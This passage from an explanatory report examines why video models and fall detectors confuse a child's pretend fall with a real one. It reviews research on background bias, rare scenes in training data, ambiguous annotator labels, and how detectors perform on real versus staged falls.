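Bae and colleagues tried to reduce these errors with a new model, MASH-VLM. It processes what the frames look like separately from how they change, and blocks direct exchange between the two inside the language model. This raised the score to 54.91% on empty scenes and to 80.25% on identifying the place in the unusual videos, where the previous best was 51.04%. But the model scored only 38.39% on identifying the unusual action, below the best existing model. The design helped most with the error of inferring a place from an action, whereas a system that mistakes indoor play for a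 fall infers the action from the place.

### Tests from 2026

A setting can also suggest an action that never takes place. Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026), in *Learning to Deny*, collected clips in which everything suggests an action that doesn't happen. For example, someone sits near a piano without playing, or basketball players dribble and pass but nobody dunks. The models chose among eleven descriptions, including the suggested action and "None". Most of the models were right more than 90% of the time when the action took place. When it didn't, the best model was right 51.5% of the time, and most scored between 20% and 35%.

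People were right about 86.6% of the clips without the action, though their task was easier because they only had to judge whether a named action was absent. The models also did much better when Abdullah and colleagues removed the missing action from the options. They could often rule out the other actions on the list, but when the missing action was an option, they tended to choose it because the scene suggested it.

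Model size helped more here than in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The three versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters, scored 19.8%, 25.1% and 45.7% on the clips without the action. Letting a model reason in writing before it answered had mixed effects. It raised the score of Ovis2.5-9B from 34.1% to 40.4%, but the reasoning version of Kimi-VL scored 20.9%, below the standard version's 29.6%.

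*MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the error depends on the strength of the association between an action and its setting. The researchers counted how often each action occurs with each room and object in a collection of household videos, then asked Qwen3-VL-8B about actions that were missing from a clip. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model correctly rejected 66.2% of the missing actions that are rare in the room shown, but only 48.6% of the most common ones. Objects had a stronger effect. The figure fell from 57.3% to 22.9%, far below chance, as the action became more typical of the object. This suggests that a toy sword or a walking frame in the living room may influence the answer more than the room itself does.

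The first part of a movement can mislead a model, just as a room can. Chen and colleagues cut videos of dives short and asked whether the diver entered the water. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 80.4% of the time when the video stopped a tenth of the way through, but only 5.9% of the time when it stopped halfway, even though the diver enters the water only near the end of the full video. A similar model might report that a child hit the floor when she had tipped over and caught herself.

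All the models in *MoHallBench* are open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the only closed model in *Learning to Deny* is GPT-4o mini. Huang and colleagues tested stronger models on their video pairs with matching backgrounds. On yes-or-no questions, scored to give credit only for consistently correct answers, GPT-4o got 26.97%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 49.15% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.84%, compared with 74.32% for people. The newest of these models has therefore closed most of the gap, but it is less clear how much of the improvement comes from reduced background bias. Because the backgrounds give no hint about the answer, a wrong answer shows that a model missed what the person did but doesn't show whether the setting misled it.

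### Removing the background

Removing the background can keep it from misleading a model, but it can also make the model less accurate on ordinary clips. Zhou and colleagues tried this with Slow-Only, a network they trained from scratch on 50 kinds of action. Software found the most clearly visible person in each clip and blacked out everything else. On swapped clips, background errors fell from 23.42% to 2.09%, and the share in which the network named the person's action rose from 9.62% to 23.34%. But its accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 49.93% to 23.46%.

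The drop shows how much useful evidence the rest of the picture contains. Someone making swimming movements is probably swimming if there is water around them. The blacked-out area also included objects and other people, so the figures don't measure what the scenery alone contributes. In the living room, blacking out the same area would remove the toy sword and the girl's cheering brother, two of the best signs that she is playing.

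Zhou and colleagues then tried to keep the context while giving the person more weight. One version processes the full clip and the cut-out person in parallel and adds the results. They also trained both versions on extra clips in which they had placed people in front of unrelated scenes, so that the setting no longer predicted the action.

| Version of the network | Correct on ordinary clips | Person's action, swapped clips | Background's action, swapped clips |
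|---|---|---|---|
| Full clip | 49.93% | 9.62% | 23.42% |
| Person only | 23.46% | 23.34% | 2.09% |
| Full clip and person | 52.15% | 12.76% | 20.36% |
| Full clip, trained with swaps | 46.56% | 14.73% | 14.41% |
| Full clip and person, trained with swaps | 39.72% | 24.27% | 7.65% |

Adding the cut-out person improved every figure slightly. Training on the swapped clips reduced background errors much more, but lowered the score on ordinary clips. This drop is expected, because the ordinary test clips have the same links between action and setting as the original training videos. A network that stops using those links scores lower on those clips, even if it would do better in a home where the links don't hold.

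VLMs are expensive to retrain, so Zhou and colleagues changed the question instead. With a neutral question, GPT-4o mini chose the background's action in 51.40% of swapped clips. The researchers had another model write and revise 20 alternatives. The best one included an instruction to ignore where the video takes place, and it lowered the rate to 41.55%. Even then, GPT-4o mini named the background's action nearly as often as the person's (46.70%).

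Whether a system should use the setting depends on how often the setting points to the right label where the system is used. In the worked example, a model that relies on the setting is more accurate than one that relies only on the movement, as long as the setting points to the right label in more than 90% of clips. That may be true for a website that sorts videos from all over the world. A camera on a bookshelf films the same room whether the girl is playing or her grandfather has collapsed, so a system using that camera could ignore the walls and the carpet with little loss of accuracy, as long as it still considered the toys and the other people.

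## Why does a very large training set still miss such cases?

A very large training set still misses such cases because additional clips mostly repeat common situations, and some situations rarely get into a dataset.

### Common parts, rare combinations

Suppose a tenth of the clips in a video collection show a young child, a tenth take place in a living room, a tenth were filmed from a shelf, a tenth show someone lying on the floor, and a tenth show a game of pretend. If these five properties are independent, 1 in 100,000 clips has all of them.

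A random sample of 100,000 clips would contain one such clip on average, but the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37%. A developer would need about 300,000 clips for a 95% chance of getting at least one, and 10 million to expect a hundred. A single example also has little influence on training. If the model's loss on the girl's clip is 1.4, that clip adds only 0.000014 to the average loss over 100,000 clips.

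Ten age groups, ten places, ten camera positions, ten postures and ten behaviours make 100,000 combinations. Even if all of them were equally common, a random sample of 100,000 clips would miss about 37,000 of the combinations.

Real properties depend on one another. Children play in living rooms more than adults do, which makes the girl's game more common than calculated, but few people upload footage from a camera on a shelf, which makes it rarer in the training set. A few situations also occur very often and a great many hardly ever, a pattern known as a long tail.

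*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this tail by searching collections of captioned web images for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects but also places and actions such as brushing teeth. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare in each collection. Across four collections of 3 million to 400 million images, the correlations between concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. Merging two such collections would therefore add far more pictures of common things than of rare ones.

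### How video gets into a dataset

Someone has to film an event, upload it and describe it before a dataset can include it. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) describes how the researchers selected the 306,245 clips in the first version of Kinetics. They searched YouTube for videos whose titles matched a list of 400 actions. An image classifier found the frames that looked most like the action, and software cut out about ten seconds around them. Up to five online workers watched each clip without sound, and at least three had to confirm that it showed the action. Finally, the researchers ranked the clips by how confidently a trained model recognised them and looked for mistakes mainly among the lowest-ranked ones.

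This procedure favours typical examples. The girl's game could enter the training set only if her father filmed it, uploaded it and gave it a title that matched an action on the list. Kay and colleagues doubted that the image classifier made the clips much less varied, since the rest of each clip could still vary. But the title search excludes everything that people don't upload or wouldn't think to name.

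Kay and colleagues also noted that their models seemed to recognise adults wrestling in a ring better than children wrestling at home, though the researchers couldn't tell whether age or setting was responsible. The models recognised crying better in babies than in older people, many of whom they misclassified. Uneven data did not always cause errors. Most of the poker players were men, but the models recognised every clip of women playing poker, perhaps because the cards and the table were enough to identify the game.

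Most research datasets of children are never shared because of privacy and ethics rules, according to *ChildPlay* (2023), a dataset about where children look. It also notes that body proportions change considerably between birth and adulthood, so footage of adults is an imperfect substitute. Tests can also leave out children. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) compared how well four models recognised the actions of people of different ages. Gemini's accuracy varied only between 83.0% and 88.2% across age groups, but the youngest group was 18 to 29, so the result doesn't show how well it recognises children's actions.

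Accidents are scarce for a different reason. Epstein and Vondrick describe Kinetics as a collection of successful actions, and argue that a model can't learn to separate what people do from what they intend unless its training data also shows them failing. The Oops dataset contains failures, but its clips come from compilations made for entertainment, and Epstein and colleagues removed scenes longer than 30 seconds, so it is unlikely to include a grandfather who slides off a sofa and lies on the carpet for ten minutes. Driving and robotics have similar gaps. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) notes that conventional driving datasets contain almost no accidents, and *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that robotics researchers often discard failed attempts.

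Developers can generate some of the missing footage. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether VLMs notice dangerous actions in the home, uses videos made with physical simulation and video-generation models. It draws on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals to include rare accidents. These reports help establish which accidents happen, but a generated video may still get the movement wrong.

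None of these studies counts how many clips show a child pretending to fall. The evidence makes it likely that such clips are rare but doesn't establish how rare.

### What captions leave out

Even if a clip of the girl's game gets into a dataset, its caption may not mention the game. People write captions for other people and leave out what seems obvious. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues call this "reporting bias" in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026). They measured how often captions mention position, number, order in time and absence. In LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, they estimated that 0.2% of captions describe what comes before or after something, and 0.1% say what is missing or untrue. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black". Both kinds of statement would help a model interpret the girl's game, for example "she will get up when the game ends"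 and "she isn't hurt".

What people mention in captions depends heavily on the instructions they are given. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. One set came from COCO, a widely used image dataset, and included a rule against describing the past or future. Under those instructions, 2 of the 100 captions mentioned order in time and 2 mentioned an absence. When Kamath and colleagues explicitly asked for this information, the counts rose to 44 and 52.

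Scale didn't make up for the missing information in tests of 32 versions of CLIP. Larger models and more training data brought no improvement in judging whether a picture shows the time before or after an event. The main versions scored between 52% and 59%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the same test, so the limit doesn't apply to every large model. On absences, though, GPT-4o scored 22.2%, slightly below chance, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 64.7%. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain came from scale and how much from better captions.

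In a smaller experiment, Kamath and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed and varied the share that involved counting. They trained the VLM LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 additional examples. Its accuracy at counting objects rose from 49.8% to 50.7% with ordinary examples, about 7% of which involved counting, and to 54.4% when 39% did.

Some captions don't match their pictures. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 5% to 36% of image-caption pairs, depending on the collection, the caption mentioned none of the concepts they identified in the image.

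### Models that differ only outside the test

Suppose every fall in a training set is fast and leaves the person lying still, while every game is slower and ends with someone moving. A network can separate the two by speed or by stillness, and either rule scores perfectly on test clips of the same kind. When a grandfather slides slowly off the sofa and lies still, the stillness rule detects the fall and the speed rule misses it. When a child throws herself down and jumps up laughing, only the speed rule raises a false alarm.

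Nothing in the training data favours one rule over the other, so the outcome may depend on the network's random starting weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. These models can behave very differently on other data. This problem differs from the one in the earlier example with carpets and lawns, where the setting was the better clue and even an ideal model would have relied on it.

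D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on the same labelled photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had first been trained on about 300 million images. The table gives each model's average accuracy across its copies, with the standard deviation in percentage points.

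| Test images | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, spread | BiT, average | BiT, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Objects in unusual settings and positions | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

Copies that scored almost the same on the standard test differed much more on pixelated images, and their standard scores barely helped predict which would do better. Scale raised the averages considerably but did not remove the differences between copies. The average drop in accuracy was still far larger than those differences, so choosing the best copy would have recovered only a little of it.

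A new camera can have a similar effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two fall detectors with equal test scores could also behave differently on footage from a camera on a bookshelf.

### The dispute over scale

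The case for large web datasets rests partly on CLIP, which was unusually robust when it appeared in 2021. ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, but CLIP lost only 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested possible reasons for this, including the size of the training set, its variety and the use of language. They trained a CLIP-type model and an ordinary classifier on the same 463,622 photographs, and found that learning from captions didn't make the model more robust. The variety of the training images explained most of CLIP's advantage.

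*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP often does well on supposedly unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, because its training data included similar ones. So a large web dataset can make a model more reliable because fewer inputs are out-of-distribution. This helps with the girl's game only to the extent that the web contains similar scenes.

Udandarao and colleagues found that filling such gaps takes disproportionately large amounts of data. Across 34 models that match images with text or generate images, performance on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples added ten points, the next ten points would take 10,000 examples. The pattern persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. On a test of 290 rare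 concepts, CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though the difference was smaller for larger models. *GuessBench* (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-4o, which was better at guessing what players had built in the game Minecraft when the answer was a common word.

Rare combinations would matter less if models could assemble them from familiar parts. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that CLIP can do this with objects. They selected test images whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. CLIP found the right image for a caption about as well with these combinations as with familiar ones, and the frequency of the individual objects in the training data predicted its success.

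But *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that how often two concepts appear together matters too. It measures this with pointwise mutual information, log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))), which is zero when they appear together as often as expected by chance. If children and people lying on floors each appear in one image in ten, we would expect both in one image in a hundred by chance. If they actually appear together in one in a thousand, the value is −2.3. CLIP was more accurate when this value was higher, and so were larger models built on CLIP.

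The result from Wiedemer and colleagues also covers only tangible objects, because actions were too hard to identify automatically. A model can find the right picture by recognising a child, a carpet and a toy sword separately, but to recognise that the child is playing dead, it also has to work out how the three relate.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) isolated the effect of variety by training models from scratch on controlled sets of images. More images with the same mix of properties didn't help the models with new combinations, but a wider range of properties and combinations did. Developers can also search for rare situations. In *Beyond the Beep* (2026), a collision-warning model trained on about 40,000 driving videos was unreliable with animals on the road, junctions at night and bad weather. Its developers searched millions of recorded drives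 for such cases and had people label the results. The new dataset has 178,500 videos, but the number of collisions rose only from about 20,000 to 24,100. Most of the added videos had no collision, which suggests that a fall detector might likewise need many videos of harmless games.

A larger training set can still help with rare cases when its source is broad enough. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 billion web examples. The additional data did little for many common benchmarks, most of them Western-centric, but brought larger gains on culturally diverse tasks. Filters meant to improve data quality could reduce this diversity, just as a filter can discard unusual clips along with bad ones.

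Giving a trained model a few examples may not make up for missing training data. *VideoNet* (2026) tests VLMs on specialised actions, such as two figure-skating jumps that differ in whether the skater uses the toe pick. The models did poorly, which the researchers attribute partly to a lack of such videos in training. Adding example videos to the question raised accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points on average.

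### What the newest models still get wrong

On some visual tasks, the newest models do better than people. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra answered 94.2% of questions about relative position correctly, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions such as how many objects are near another, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The comparison is approximate because people and models answered different subsets of questions. The study also couldn't determine whether scale, better data or something else produced the models' lead.

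Other tests show large gaps in models' visual abilities. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture, people scored 96.1% and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5. In *HumanSightBench*, eight models each tried 2,876 questions three times, and 16.0% of the questions went unsolved in every attempt. That figure excludes GPT-6 Astra, which was added later and ranked first or joint first in 14 of 21 visual abilities but trailed another model in perceiving colour.

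*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 mistakes by 24 models on tasks that people solve by intuition. Errors in perception made up 53% of the mistakes, and errors in abstract reasoning only 5%. In most of the rest, the model failed to infer something the picture implies, such as a person's intent. When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason. Similar training data could explain this, but so could features of the tasks.

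*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants, which the researchers built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

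The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated each model's chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, and the average for these five was 86%. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, its chance of getting all 16 answers right would be 0.97^16, or 61%. The average was higher because the models repeatedly fail a few questions and almost always get the others right.

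Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Longer reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with others. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones. This fits the view that reasoning can't recover a detail missing from the model's representation of the image.

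Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of four people solved its original version. People got 90.8% of the original versions of those questions right. The best models therefore make fewer mistakes than people on a single try, but they make different ones. In the larger set of candidate questions, people were most accurate on the visual questions, where models were weakest.

These error rates don't carry over to a home camera, because the questions use text and still images, and the researchers chose ones that had caused mistakes. But some of the failures resemble the problem with the girl's game. In 8% of wrong answers, a model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Together, the models got that variant wrong in 78 of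 108 attempts, while they made only 11 errors on the other three variants combined. A father who tests his camera by lying down on the carpet a few times could easily miss the one variation it gets wrong.

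## What do ambiguous labels teach a model?

When annotators disagree about a kind of clip, training pushes the model's probability for each label towards the share of annotators who chose it. If developers keep only the majority label for each clip before training, the model learns to be confident about clips that annotators disagreed about.

### Four problems with labels

Suppose ten annotators watch the girl throw herself onto the carpet and must label it "fall" or "no fall". "No fall" is correct, but it puts her in the same category as someone reading on the sofa, so some annotators choose "fall" as the closer description. Neither this label set nor OmniFall's longer list has a label for her game, and more careful annotators wouldn't change that.

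Letting annotators write in their own labels helps only if the developers keep those answers. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes an emotion dataset whose developers dropped free-text "other" answers and rescaled the rest, and warns that this can make annotators appear to agree more than they did. If six of the ten annotators write "playing", three choose "fall" and one chooses "lie down", the same procedure labels the girl's clip 75% "fall".

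Annotators can also disagree when a suitable label exists, as with the child who turns a stumble into a roll. *Visual Question* (2016), a study of when people agree on answers to questions about images, lists insufficient visual evidence, lack of expertise and different levels of detail among the reasons for disagreement. For 51.6% of the questions about real photographs, at most one of ten people disagreed with the rest.

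Annotators who agree that a clip shows a fall may still mark different start and end times. Other labels are mistakes, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button or overlooks a person at the edge of the picture. A second check can correct a mistake, but it can't supply a missing label and may only repeat a disagreement.

### How a 60% vote becomes an alarm

Suppose a training set has 1,000 clips of playful tumbles, all with nearly the same representation. Each clip gets a label from one annotator, and 600 are labelled "fall". If the model assigns every clip a probability q of "fall", its average loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). This is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.673 at q = 0.6 and 0.984 at q = 0.9. The loss is lowest at exactly q = 0.6, the fraction of clips labelled "fall".

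In general, if a share p of annotators chose a label and the model gives it probability q, the average gradient for that label's raw score is q − p (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026, *Same Target, Different Basins*). Training therefore moves q toward p, and on average leaves the score unchanged once the two are equal. A large network may instead memorise each training clip's label, but that doesn't help it with new clips.

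With a threshold of 50%, the system reports all 1,000 tumbles as falls, even though 40% of annotators saw no fall.

A majority vote removes those annotators' labels from the training data as well. If six of ten annotators label a tumble "fall", the vote makes "fall" its only label, and the model's best output for it rises from 60% to 100%. A threshold of 80% could have stopped the system from reporting tumbles while it still reported falls that all ten annotators recognised. After the vote, both kinds of clip have the same label, so no threshold can separate them.

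The test labels usually come from the same vote, which hides the problem. A model that labels every tumble a fall scores 100% on these clips, but it would score only 60% if each clip's label came from one randomly chosen annotator. Neither score measures how many of the children really fell.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Random labeling mistakes have little effect on a model's decisions. If annotators accidentally mislabel 5% of clear falls, the best probability the model can give for a clear fall drops from 100% to 95%, still far above most thresholds. Consistent mistakes are worse, because the model learns them and scores higher on a test whose labels contain the same mistakes.

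Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Software flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and about 6% were wrong in ImageNet.

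Many of these were more than simple mistakes. The workers rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels, but a majority agreed on the software's replacement for only 1,428 of the images. A majority said both labels applied to 597 images and neither applied to 293. The workers reached no majority on the other 598.

On images whose wrong labels had a clear correction, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. An ordinary test, which uses the original labels, would therefore favour the larger models on these images. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet, but Northcutt and colleagues calculated that the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if there were only 6% more mislabelled images.

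Correcting the labels in video datasets has changed how models rank. *TimeLens* (2025) re-annotated three datasets that test whether a model can find when a described event happens. In one, Charades-STA, 34.9% of samples had inaccurate annotations. With the original labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below open models that it clearly beat after re-annotation. The annotators also replaced unclear descriptions, so better timings explain only part of the change.

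### When does a fall begin and end?

A fall lasts about a second, so small differences in timing can greatly reduce the agreement between annotators. Researchers often measure this agreement by dividing the time that both annotators marked by the time that at least one marked. If two annotators each mark one second, but one starts 0.3 seconds later, their agreement is 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%. The same delay in a ten-second game gives 94% agreement.

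People often disagree about where one event ends and the next begins. In *Can an LVLM Perceive Event Boundaries Like a Human?*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.294 for an existing dataset of short clips, and 0.345 when ten people judged 100 possible boundaries in long first-person videos.

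Kang and colleagues then compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements with the majority's. The model ranked sixth among the eleven judges (ten people and the model). It agreed with the majority on 70% of the boundaries where the vote wasn't tied, and on 87% of the 23 where all ten people agreed. Some apparent model errors therefore reflect disagreement among people, although the model still got about three of the unanimous cases wrong.

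Precise instructions can help annotators agree. For *AskStream* (2026), two annotators followed a set protocol to mark the period in which a video assistant could appropriately ask or answer a question, and their marks differed by only about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. A fall dataset could define the start of a fall as the first frame in which the hips drop. Annotators could apply that rule consistently, but they would label a controlled drop and a collapse the same way.

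It may be easier to make annotators agree on timing than on meaning. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people mark events in 30 surveillance-style videos and label them normal or abnormal. Each person annotated half of their videos from scratch and half with suggestions from a model. The suggestions reduced the spread of start times by 27% and of end times by 42%. Variation in the normal and abnormal labels, measured as entropy, fell only from 0.64 to 0.60, and annotators reversed 32% of the suggested labels. But entropy is a crude measure of disagreement here, because it also rises when a video contains both normal and abnormal events. The study was also too small to rule out that the suggestions subtly influenced people's judgement.

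Developers then have to combine the different start and end times. In *HD-EPIC* (2025), a dataset of first-person videos, at least three people mark each action. If the two most consistent annotators overlap by more than half, the dataset keeps their combined span. Otherwise, it keeps the best annotator's marks. *Uncovering Anomalous Events for Marine Environmental Monitoring via Visual Anomaly Detection* (2025) instead averages the marks of 16 people frame by frame. A frame that 12 of them included gets a value of 75%, which preserves the uncertainty about when an event starts and ends.

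### Noise or information?

One view treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a single true answer, since the girl either lost control or didn't. On this view, a majority vote improves the labels if each annotator is right more than half the time and they err independently. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But if each labels only 40% of playful tumbles correctly, a majority of five gets only about 32% of them right.

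*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposing view that when annotators have good reasons to differ, the correct target is the distribution of their votes. This is most convincing for a question such as whether a message is polite, which may have no answer beyond people's opinions. Whether a child lost her balance is a matter of fact, but the clip may not show enough to tell, in which case a split vote is a useful sign that the evidence is weak.

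Training on the distribution means giving each clip a soft label, such as 60% "fall" and 40% "no fall", instead of a single answer. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, tested this with CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human judgements for each of 10,000 tiny images. They trained eight types of network on either the soft labels or the original single labels. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on images similar to the training images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less familiar ones, such as zebras for the category "horse". They also made the networks much less confident when wrong, but only slightly less confident when right.

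Later experiments also found a larger effect on confidence than on accuracy. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared soft labels with majority votes on CIFAR-10H. Soft labels raised accuracy from 85.7% to 86.9% and shrank the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy from about 7 percentage points to 2. Singh and colleagues tested soft labels on one image dataset and two text datasets. The models' outputs moved closer to the annotators' votes on all three, but accuracy rose on only one, from 51.8% to 55.3%.

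The family's camera would benefit by outputting 60% for a tumble that annotators disagreed about and nearly 100% for an obvious fall, so a higher threshold could separate the two. That threshold would also miss the grandfather if annotators had disagreed about slow slides like his.

Soft labels also cost more. With ten votes per clip, the same budget covers a tenth as many clips, which may mean fewer unusual situations in the training set. A few votes also give only a rough estimate of how annotators as a whole would split. If 60% of all annotators would call a clip a fall, five chosen at random will all agree about 9% of the time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that with few votes per image, training on a single vote, drawn at random in each pass through the data, worked slightly better than training on the soft label.

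*ViClaim* (2025), a dataset of claims made in videos, keeps soft labels but gives more weight to annotators whom a statistical model rates as reliable. This reduces the influence of careless annotators. But if the model treats frequent disagreement with others as a sign of unreliability, it could also reduce the influence of the one person who recognises a game when everyone else sees a fall.

### Do vision-language models know what divides people?

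A VLM trained on many people's descriptions might be less certain where people disagree. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 images, each paired with a statement. Five people judged whether the image showed the statement to be true, showed it to be false or left it open. The same people also judged each statement from a caption instead of the image. All five agreed on 105 statements when they read the captions and 92 when they saw the images, so seeing the images did not increase agreement overall.

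The 13 VLMs in the study, all open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, matched people's votes less closely on images than on captions. On images, the correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was typically only 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Such a model could therefore be confident that the girl has fallen even if people watching her would be divided.

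### Whose judgement do the labels record?

When 60% of annotators choose a label for a clip, that figure depends on who the annotators are as well as on the clip. *Cross-Cultural Safety Judgments in Child Environments* (Anemeta and Rzepka, 2025), a study from Hokkaido University, compared safety judgements by people and VLMs in four languages. Parents, carers and school staff in Japan and Poland photographed rooms that children use, with hazards such as scissors and electric cables. For 16 of the photographs, 48 people named up to three dangers, rated them and wrote what they would do. Five models from the GPT and Gemini families did the same task ten times per photograph in each language.

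People and models largely agreed on obvious dangers. For one photograph, Polish speakers rated the scissors 4.5 out of 5 on average, and the models rated them between 4.0 and 5.0. But people also mentioned general conditions such as clutter, while the models tended to list separate objects. The suggested actions differed more:

| Suggested action | Polish speakers | Japanese speakers | All people | All models |
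|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the object | 64.4% | 46.1% | 53.6% | 52.7% |
| Block access | 14.7% | 17.0% | 15.3% | 10.1% |
| Move it elsewhere | 4.9% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 7.5% |
| Warn or supervise | 9.2% | 8.3% | 11.4% | 16.7% |

The models were told each child's age and the country, but these details didn't seem to affect their answers. In Japanese, they suggested moving the object 11.0% of the time, more often than in the other languages but less often than Japanese speakers did.

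These differences are only suggestive, because just nine people answered in Polish and 13 in Japanese. Language is also an imperfect substitute for culture. Of the 16 people whose backgrounds the study lists, apparently those who answered in English, six were from Japan. The photographs show rooms, so nobody judged a child's movement or whether a tumble was play. Still, if people differ over what to do about scissors on a table, they may also differ over when an adult should step into a rough game. A soft label from annotators in one country would then reflect how opinions divide in that country.

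### "Unclear" as a label

Developers can also let annotators answer "unclear". This separates a clip in which the sofa hides the girl from one that plainly shows her playing, without collecting ten votes per clip.

Annotators may not choose an "unclear" label when it is needed. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, people rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For images, average confidence was 5.4 when all five people agreed and 4.8 when they split three to two. People who disagree about a tumble may also each feel sure, so "unclear" can't replace a record of the votes. The label also combines different problems, since an annotator may choose it because the view is blocked, the definition doesn't cover the case or the clip is tedious to watch.

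Models may not learn to use the label well either. When most people said that an image didn't show whether a statement was true, the VLMs gave the same answer 42% to 84% of the time, depending on the model.

Some researchers leave out unclear cases. Northcutt and colleagues did so when they calculated accuracy with corrected labels, because an answer is hard to score when nobody knows the right one. Doing the same for a fall detector would leave out many of the cases most like the girl's game, as with the clips removed from Oops.

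Keeping "unclear" as a label affects when the alarm sounds. Suppose six of ten annotators call a clip a fall, but two of those six choose "unclear" if that option is available. The model's ideal score for "fall" drops from 60% to 40%, so a system with a 50% threshold no longer raises the alarm. That is welcome if the clip shows the girl playing, but dangerous if it shows her grandfather sliding down behind the sofa. The developers therefore have to decide what the system does when "unclear" gets a high score. It could ask aloud whether the person is all right, though this would interrupt more games.

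## How well do fall detectors work on real falls?

Most fall detectors work much worse on real falls than on the staged falls that developers use to train and test them. A model that finds nearly every fall in its own test set may miss half or more of the falls in accident videos. Some detectors also raise many false alarms a day when used in a home instead of a laboratory.

### Why datasets contain staged falls

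Real falls are rare in any one home. About 30% of people over 65 fall at least once a year, and Bagalà, Becker and colleagues estimated in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (2012) that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days. Staging falls is much faster. For eHomeSeniors, a public dataset that Junca and Junca later used, six adults performed 15 types of fall five times each, or about 450 in total. Researchers can't ask frail people to stage falls, though, and people who let researchers film their homes rarely want the footage published.

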